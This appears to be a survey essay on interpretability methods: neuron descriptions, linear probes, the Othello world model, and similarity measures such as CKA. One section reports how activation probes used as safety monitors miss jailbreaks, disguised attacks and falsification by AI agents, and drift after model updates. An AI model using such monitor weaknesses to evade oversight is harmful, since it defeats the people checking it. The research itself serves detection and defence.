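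For the polysemantic neurons that remain, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron responds to one thing early in training, then to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explanation is harder to test than the relabelling. A short chain of associations can link almost any two things, so a plausible chain alone is weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if researchers watch each step appear during training, as Cammarata has in some cases, or correctly predict the next step. The V-shape label is better supported because it also covers flames and water jets, which nobody would have expected a cat-and-car neuron to detect.

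The evidence from InceptionV1 is mixed. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron seemed to cover. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. However, Cammarata reportedly found that autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the neurons they came from.

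### Neurons in large language models

Neurons in recent language models are slightly more complicated than the ones described so far. In a common design called SwiGLU, each neuron compares its input vector x with two learned vectors, a gate g and a second vector u:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. It is close to zero when g·x is very negative and close to g·x when g·x is large and positive. The neuron multiplies a fixed output vector w by its activation a and adds the result to the residual stream. Since u·x can be positive or negative, so can a. A positive activation adds a multiple of w and a negative one subtracts it, so researchers often describe the two signs, or poles, of a neuron separately.

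In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. According to the essay, these percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job. For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines, which someone could call one topic or three.

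Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to replace such judgements with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They reasoned that neurons would be a poor unit of study if they rarely played identifiable roles, if they responded strongly to inputs too varied to describe briefly, or if no description could predict when they fire. They tested all three possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them.

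To see how many neurons matter at once, the team ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. The team then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's activations into "modes", putting together those that work in similar ways. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

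AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only the description could distinguish passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the team ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that the procedure could have repaired. Agents also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would probably not have been possible if the descriptions had only summarised a few top examples.

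A random direction is an important control for results of this kind, because any mixture of neurons has some texts that activate it most, and an agent that has to describe them will usually find something to write. Bolukbasi's team saw apparent meanings in mixtures of BERT neurons. If random mixtures had equally few modes and equally predictive descriptions, the results would reflect the agents more than the neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but their best-known numbers use other comparisons. The 95% is relative to random text, a fairly easy contrast, and the 73% is relative to the largest possible repair.

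Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. They also built a system for tracing circuits directly between neurons.

### What a neuron adds to the model

A tuning curve describes only which inputs activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap also studied the output side, using a technique called the J-lens to find which words a neuron's output vector favours. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John", both on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the fourth Gospel, which is attributed to John. The neuron's top examples look unrelated, and an automated description based on them does not mention the shared name.

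Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, so facts are spread out, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

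*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with methods that need training. An agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their top passages, their descriptions and the words they promote, without any labelled examples.

| Use | Result for neurons |
|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
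| Steering: adding a neuron's output vector to change behaviour | About as good as trained methods |
| Auditing fine-tuned models | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviours |
| Checking models trained to forget hazardous knowledge | Helped show that most methods tested appear to hide the knowledge, not remove it |

These comparisons are more useful than another count of interpretable neurons, because a neuron with the wrong label would usually be a bad detector. The steering result is especially informative because steering depends on how a neuron affects the model as well as on what activates it. For detection, training a classifier is probably still the better choice when labelled examples are available.

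### What the critics measured

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the sparsity result holds beyond one model. The study covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allows the same 2.9% rise in loss and measures how many neurons a model has to keep on each token. In every family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

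| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Its test kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%, but did not prune a shared expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%, which is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

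The same study found that neurons in experts can look selective because of the router, which chooses experts for each token. A neuron that receives only a narrow range of tokens will have a narrow range of top examples. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

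testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on. Researchers want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, so good descriptions of neurons on familiar text may not be worth much. The post suggests testing them on patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt, gibberish, strings that trigger odd behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. BERT's neurons already showed that a description can fit one dataset and fail on another. And because the loss is an average over many tokens, a 2.9% rise could conceal a complete failure on a rare kind of text.

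Even perfect descriptions of individual neurons would not explain complex behaviour. If a prediction depends on 286,000 neurons, nobody can understand it by reading 286,000 descriptions, and the descriptions do not show how the neurons interact. The problem is smaller for one particular behaviour, because most of those neurons may have little to do with it. Circuit tracing of the kind Arora and colleagues built can help here, but the single neuron is then only a starting point, as it became in neuroscience.

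### Whether the method failed

The borrowed procedure of naming a neuron after its top examples failed in its original form. It gave the wrong answer for the cat-and-car neuron, an unstable answer for BERT and an incomplete one for the "John" neuron. The studies of 2026 get better results because they also examine what suppresses a neuron, what it adds to the model and whether its description predicts new cases. Electrophysiologists could rarely do all of this for one cell, but interpretability researchers could have done more of it from the start.

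The field seems to have given up too early on the idea that single neurons are useful to study. Much of the evidence against it came from small or old language models and from a 2014 image classifier, whose deep layers still come out messy when Cammarata retrains the original architecture. Work by Goodfire and the Anthropic fellows, including interventions, now supports the claim that most MLP neurons in current models have a few describable roles. That claim comes closest to "durable under stated conditions", the conditions being strong activations and fairly ordinary text.

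That claim does not apply to the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the stream, because it needs much more compression, but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that interference would create too much noise if superposition were everywhere. Another is that a method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

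Researchers have not settled whether superposition also affects the neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), published two months before Cammarata's essay, starts from the premise that neurons are polysemantic and contribute to different features in different contexts. Cammarata's reinterpretation of InceptionV1 removes the best-known example of superposition in a real network, but it does not explain why autoencoders found curve detectors there that researchers had not seen in the neurons.

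## Decoding information from activations with probes

A group of neurons can carry information that no single neuron shows clearly. Each cell in the motor cortex, for example, fires for a wide range of arm movements, but in the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues combined the firing of many cells and recovered the direction in which a monkey was reaching. In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues used the pattern of activity across many voxels in brain scans to tell whether a person was looking at a face, a house or a cat, even when they left out the voxels that responded most to that category. Hu and colleagues count both studies among those that turned neuroscientists' attention from single cells to populations.

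Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes for network layers in 2016. For a yes-or-no property, the procedure is:

1. Choose the property and label some examples, such as sentences whose main verb is or is not in the past tense (y = 1 or 0).
2. Run the network on each example and record the activation vector x at one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
3. Fit a weight vector w and a number b so that p = σ(w·x + b) comes close to the labels, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fit minimises −Σ[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖². The last term, called regularisation, discourages large weights, which often reflect accidents of the training examples.
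4. Measure the probe's accuracy on examples held back from the fit.

As with brain scans, high accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the layer, but not that the network uses it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer might encode something else, such as the topic, that affects both the probed layer's activations and the refusal.

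### How much the probe learns by itself

Even the claim that information is available needs care, because the probe is itself a trained model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could learn without any help from linguistic structure in the activations. Their probes read the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, and gave each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

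| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is no better than the linear one at the real task but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer or training on fewer examples raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

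*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has one fixed tag in the control. Control tasks also assume that the activations cannot already encode the random task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that adapts a language model with a prompt scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

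Researchers still use this kind of control, adapting it to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which intermediate states of a model's reasoning will help it answer directly. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The controls shuffle labels only among states at the same position, so a probe that relied on position would do no better than its control. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls.

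Description-length probing replaces accuracy with a measure of how easily the probe extracts the property. The measure is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label given 50% takes 1 bit and one given 97% takes about 0.04. In one version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels, and both sides train a probe on it and use that probe to encode the next batch. A probe that needs 40,000 examples to reach 97% accuracy produces a much longer message than one that reaches the same accuracy with 400. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies this method to Hewitt and Liang's data and reports that it avoids the search for a suitably restrained probe.

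None of these measures reveals whether the input text gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares a probe with a floor, which is the score of a classifier that sees only simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Published probes predicted users' age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier that only counted short runs of text in the same conversations reached 92–98%. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the chatbot represents them. Probes for whether a statement is true beat a text classifier by a wider margin. Garg trained the classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested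 it on Spanish–English translations, where it scored 49%, about chance, while the published probes reached 97%.

### Information the network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that are useless for their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. They probed for tense on new sentences, some in the past tense and some not, with no key words shared between the probe's training and test sets. Probe accuracy was 82.8% for one of the networks trained on the past-tense data, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

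Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. In a related experiment, starting from random embeddings lowered accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. But some incidental encoding remained. The team also trained networks on strings of letters where only the first letter mattered, and inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. Probes could still detect the c well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less of this useless information, which suggests that spare capacity partly explains why networks encode it.

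To find out what a network uses, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the decoded information and watched for a change in behaviour. They trained a linear probe, projected the activations onto the space that the probe ignores, and trained another probe on what remained. For a single direction w, the projection is

x ← x − (w·x / ‖w‖²)w

They repeated this until a new probe did no better than guessing the most common label, then passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

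| Property removed | Probe accuracy before (most common label) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

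BERT's word prediction clearly depends on the directions that carry part of speech. Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing the information about them did not make BERT's predictions worse. Removing information about grammatical relations lowered accuracy to 7.1%, but this is much weaker evidence that BERT uses that information than it seems, because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage.

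These results apply to only one step of the computation, and BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. In this experiment, the input also included the word BERT was predicting. When they hid the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while the random control gave 57.5%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal, but six is too few to show that the two are unrelated in general.

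### The Othello board

The strongest evidence that a probe can find something a network uses comes from experiments with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "E3", not the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games could not explain this accuracy, because a version trained without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02%.

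The team then probed for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

To test whether the network used this representation, they adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top N predictions with the N moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both wrong and missing moves as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Even for boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

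Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the nonlinearity came from the choice of labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it stores each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for black and white. We can see why by writing each distinction as +1 or −1:

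black = mine × black's turn

"Mine" means black when it is black's turn and white on the next turn. Finding a piece's colour therefore requires multiplying two quantities, whose turn it is and whether the piece is "mine". Both are easy to read, but a linear probe can only add them, so it fails on colour.

The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as much as the gradient method had. This settled most of the dispute, because the later layers responded to these directions as the new account predicted. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the linear encoding, even in a network with one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found evidence that seven other language models trained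 on the game represent the board.

Garg's floor, a classifier that used who had placed each disc but not later colour changes, scored 80% on black and white. The earlier linear probe scored lower, so its result gave no evidence that the network tracked those changes. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, the linear probe recovered 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

The board does not explain everything that Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network often identifies the legal moves before the layer where the whole board can be decoded. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler rules, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Training data matters too. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work in which a version trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening but reject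 it after another that led to the same board.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) found that decoded chess boards had no causal role in most of its 24 models. One test chose legal moves to make the board probe as wrong as possible. With a model trained on 10 million random games, these moves led the model to make an illegal move in 54% of games, compared with 67% for random moves. If the model relied on the decoded board, confusing the probe should have caused more illegal moves than playing randomly. But these probes read the last layer, where little computation remains, so the test is weaker evidence about boards stored in earlier layers. The Othello finding has held up under specific conditions, chiefly when models are trained on random legal games.

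### Probes as monitors

AI companies also use probes to watch for misuse. The model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The team tested them on an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with the same model prompted to act as a classifier:

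| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed newly disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

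The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all the tokens, and a short harmful request barely changes an average over 900,000 tokens. The selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the prompted model. Using the probe for most prompts and Gemini for the roughly 8% on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

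Papers on monitors often report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many positives when its false-positive rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the cases, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Low false-positive rates matter because misuse is rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful prompt, even if it misses none.

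A probe used as a monitor can also fail when the model it reads is updated. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds unchanged through 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in the main comparisons, because an update can raise all the scores without changing their order. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts corrected the rate in all nine cases of the first phase, without new labels.

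Other updates damage the ranking itself. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that mapping the new model's activations back onto the old ones repaired every damaged monitor in a targeted test. Shire and Kim found that this kind of mapping often left the false-positive rate wrong, so the threshold still needs a separate check.

Probes can perform poorly on new data even if the model stays the same. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), standard probes trained on one set of mathematics problems, MATH, had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another, GSM8K. Probes that used each activation's relation to a fixed set of reference examples reached 0.75.

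### Why a good detector may explain little

A probe's weights show how to predict a property, which can differ from how the network represents it. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the property and n is something unrelated, such as the length of the text. The probe x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly. It gives the second neuron as much weight as the first, although that neuron alone contains no information about s. Brain decoders have the same problem, so a large weight on a voxel does not show that the voxel responds to the stimulus. Adding the probe's direction (1, −1) to the activations to steer the network would also change its internal measure of length. This is one possible reason why, in the cases Joshi and colleagues mention, an accurate probe's direction fails to steer a model reliably.

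The direction a probe finds may also be only one of many that can be used to detect the same concept. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes that detected deceptive arguments with over 90% accuracy in the best cases. They then repeatedly removed the direction they had found and trained a new probe, and recovered between 20 and nearly 100 directions that detected deception, depending on the model.

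*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats better prediction from activations as useful in itself for an alarm, but not as evidence of a causal state inside the model. A monitor that relies on the vocabulary of known attacks can catch many of them without detecting harmful intent. However, it will miss attackers who write differently, and testing it on the known attacks will not reveal this problem.

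## Comparing the representations of two networks

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to label. Researchers often ask broader questions, such as whether two networks represent their inputs in the same way. They can't compare the activations neuron by neuron, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons, and neuron 12 in one has no particular connection to neuron 12 in the other. Neuroscientists had the same problem comparing a human brain scan with recordings from single cells in a monkey.

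Their solution was representational similarity analysis (RSA). Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, characterise a representation by the distances between the responses to a set of stimuli. The procedure is:

1. Present the same stimuli to both systems and record each response as a vector.
2. Within each system, calculate the distance between the vectors for every pair of stimuli and put the results in a matrix.
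3. Correlate the entries of the two matrices.

The two systems need to share only the stimuli. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, and correlated matrices from brain scans, electrical recordings and the layers of a convolutional network. *Representational maps in the brain*, a review, describes how Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared humans with monkeys this way, using both scans and single-cell recordings. The matrices don't capture how activity changes over time, so comparing two networks' dynamics requires other methods.

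### Which differences a measure ignores

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method, finds a weighted sum of one network's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. One common score is the average of the squared correlations. This score stays the same if we rotate, stretch or mix either network's activations, as long as the change is linear and reversible. A good argument for ignoring such changes is that the next layer's weights could undo them, leaving the network's output unchanged.

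Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that this ignores too much. They proved that any measure with this property gives every representation the same score once there are at least as many independent neurons as inputs. They also pointed out that training is sensitive to stretching, and that networks trained from different random weights tend to develop similar large directions of variation. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), whose linear version is

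CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are matrices of the two networks' activations, with a row for each input, a column for each neuron, and each column's average subtracted. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is closely related to RSA because it also equals the normalised overlap between two matrices of similarities between inputs, but it uses dot products instead of distances. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number does not change the score, but stretching one direction more than another does.

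Suppose three networks, each with two neurons, receive four pictures:

| Network and neuron | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: animal or vehicle | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A2: small or large | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B1: animal or vehicle | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| B2: small or large | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C1: animal or vehicle | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| C2: facing left or right | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

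For A and B, YᵀX has 12 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator of CKA is 12² + 4² = 160. The denominator is √(4² + 4²) × √(36² + 4²), or about 204.9, which gives a CKA of 0.78. For B and C, the only nonzero entry of YᵀX is 36, so CKA is 36² / (36² + 4²), or 0.99. CCA ranks the pairs in the opposite order, with 1 for A and B and 0.5 for B and C.

Neither ranking is a mistake. A and B encode the same two properties, and a later layer could easily rescale them. B and C agree on the property that accounts for 90% of their variation and on nothing else. Choosing a measure therefore means adopting a hypothesis about what matters in a representation:

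| Measure | The score does not change under | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with rank correlation | Rotation, uniform scaling, any change that keeps the order of the distances | What matters is which pairs of inputs are more alike than others |
| CCA | Any reversible linear change | What matters is what a linear readout could extract, however faint |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | What matters is the pattern of similarities, above all along the largest directions |

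All three methods give the same result when a layer's axes are rotated. That suits the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. But David Bau's team found a match between single neurons and concepts that disappeared when they rotated a layer's axes, and none of the three methods could have detected that match.

A low CKA between two training runs may reflect the training procedure rather than any difference in what the networks compute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small linear autoencoders, which compress their input and rebuild it. Two of these can rebuild the data equally well even if one stretches its internal representation, because its decoder can undo the stretch. With plain gradient descent and unlimited data, none of 500 pairs of runs had a CKA within 0.01 of a perfect score. Adding weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reliably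 produced nearly perfect scores given enough data.

### Tests of reliability

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks with the same ten-layer design but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4–15.1% for the various forms of CCA. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well. CKA also suggested that more than half the layers in a very deep network were nearly identical to the last one. Consistent with this, the accuracy of probes stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

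Matching layers is a fairly easy task, however. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether the measures respond to changes that affect what a representation can be used for. They took the last layer of BERT and deleted its principal components (its independent directions of variation), starting with the smallest. As a yardstick, they used the distance between two BERT models trained from different random weights. They then recorded how much they had to delete before each measure exceeded that distance, and how far a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen by then from its original 80%:

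| Measure | Components deleted | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted form of CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so CKA barely changed even though the probe lost more than half of its advantage over chance. The weighted CCA was too sensitive. It scored layer 7 of one BERT as further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, did consistently well in a larger benchmark that compared the scores with differences in accuracy. On one set of networks in the benchmark, no measure predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance.

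A few unusual inputs can also largely determine the score. In 2022, MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that moving a small number of points could change CKA greatly without changing what the network does. If a flat boundary separates two classes, pushing some points further out on their own side leaves every classification the same. But those points then account for much of the variance, and CKA gives heavy weight to directions with high variance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) derives that CKA's sensitivity to a change in a principal component depends on the square of that component's variance, while the sensitivity of a measure related to Procrustes depends on the variance itself.

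Small samples create a different problem. If we shuffle the inputs of one network so that the pairing is random, the expected CKA is not zero but

√(P_X · P_Y) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and P is a representation's effective dimension, which is high when the variation is spread evenly over many directions. Two unrelated representations with an effective dimension of 256 would score about 0.25 on 1,024 inputs. With far more dimensions than inputs, unrelated data can score close to 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with this bias, and a debiased version of CKA has an expected score of zero on shuffled data. Sampling error remains. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between vision models settled down at about 10,000 images, and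 a version that emphasises small distances needed 30,000.

CKA can also be far too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower the score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of networks that compute the same function but whose CKA approaches zero, because the score is sensitive to duplicated features and unequal scaling.

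### Easy features dominate the score

In the example above, B and C scored 0.99 because they shared one large feature. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that training can produce this situation without anyone constructing it. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, an easy one that a linear rule can compute and a hard one that needs a highly nonlinear rule. Under RSA, this network looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy property, even though it also computed the hard one. This happens because the easy property accounts for more of the variation in the activations, and RSA, like many other analyses, treats variation as a sign of importance.

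It is an error to infer from a shared easy property that two networks compute the same things. A shuffled control would not reveal it, because the networks really do share the property. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) also warns of the reverse error. Two networks that compute the same functions can look different if easy features account for more of the variation in one network's representations. A researcher who suspects either problem can train probes for particular properties, or remove the largest components and repeat the comparison.

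### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim based on similarity scores comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and texts are like shadows of the same world, and better models recover more of that world.

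Huh and colleagues mainly used a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. For each input, it gives the share of the k closest inputs in one network that are also among the k closest in the other. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. To compare vision models with language models, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that even the best pair shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours, though chance would give only about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak agreement.

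They also offered a theoretical argument. Consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time. In an idealised case, training gives it representations f for which

f(a)·f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

The right-hand side depends only on how often the two events occur together. If pictures and captions each identified the underlying event completely, networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. The team acknowledged that real captions leave out most of what a picture contains.

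### Recalibrating the evidence

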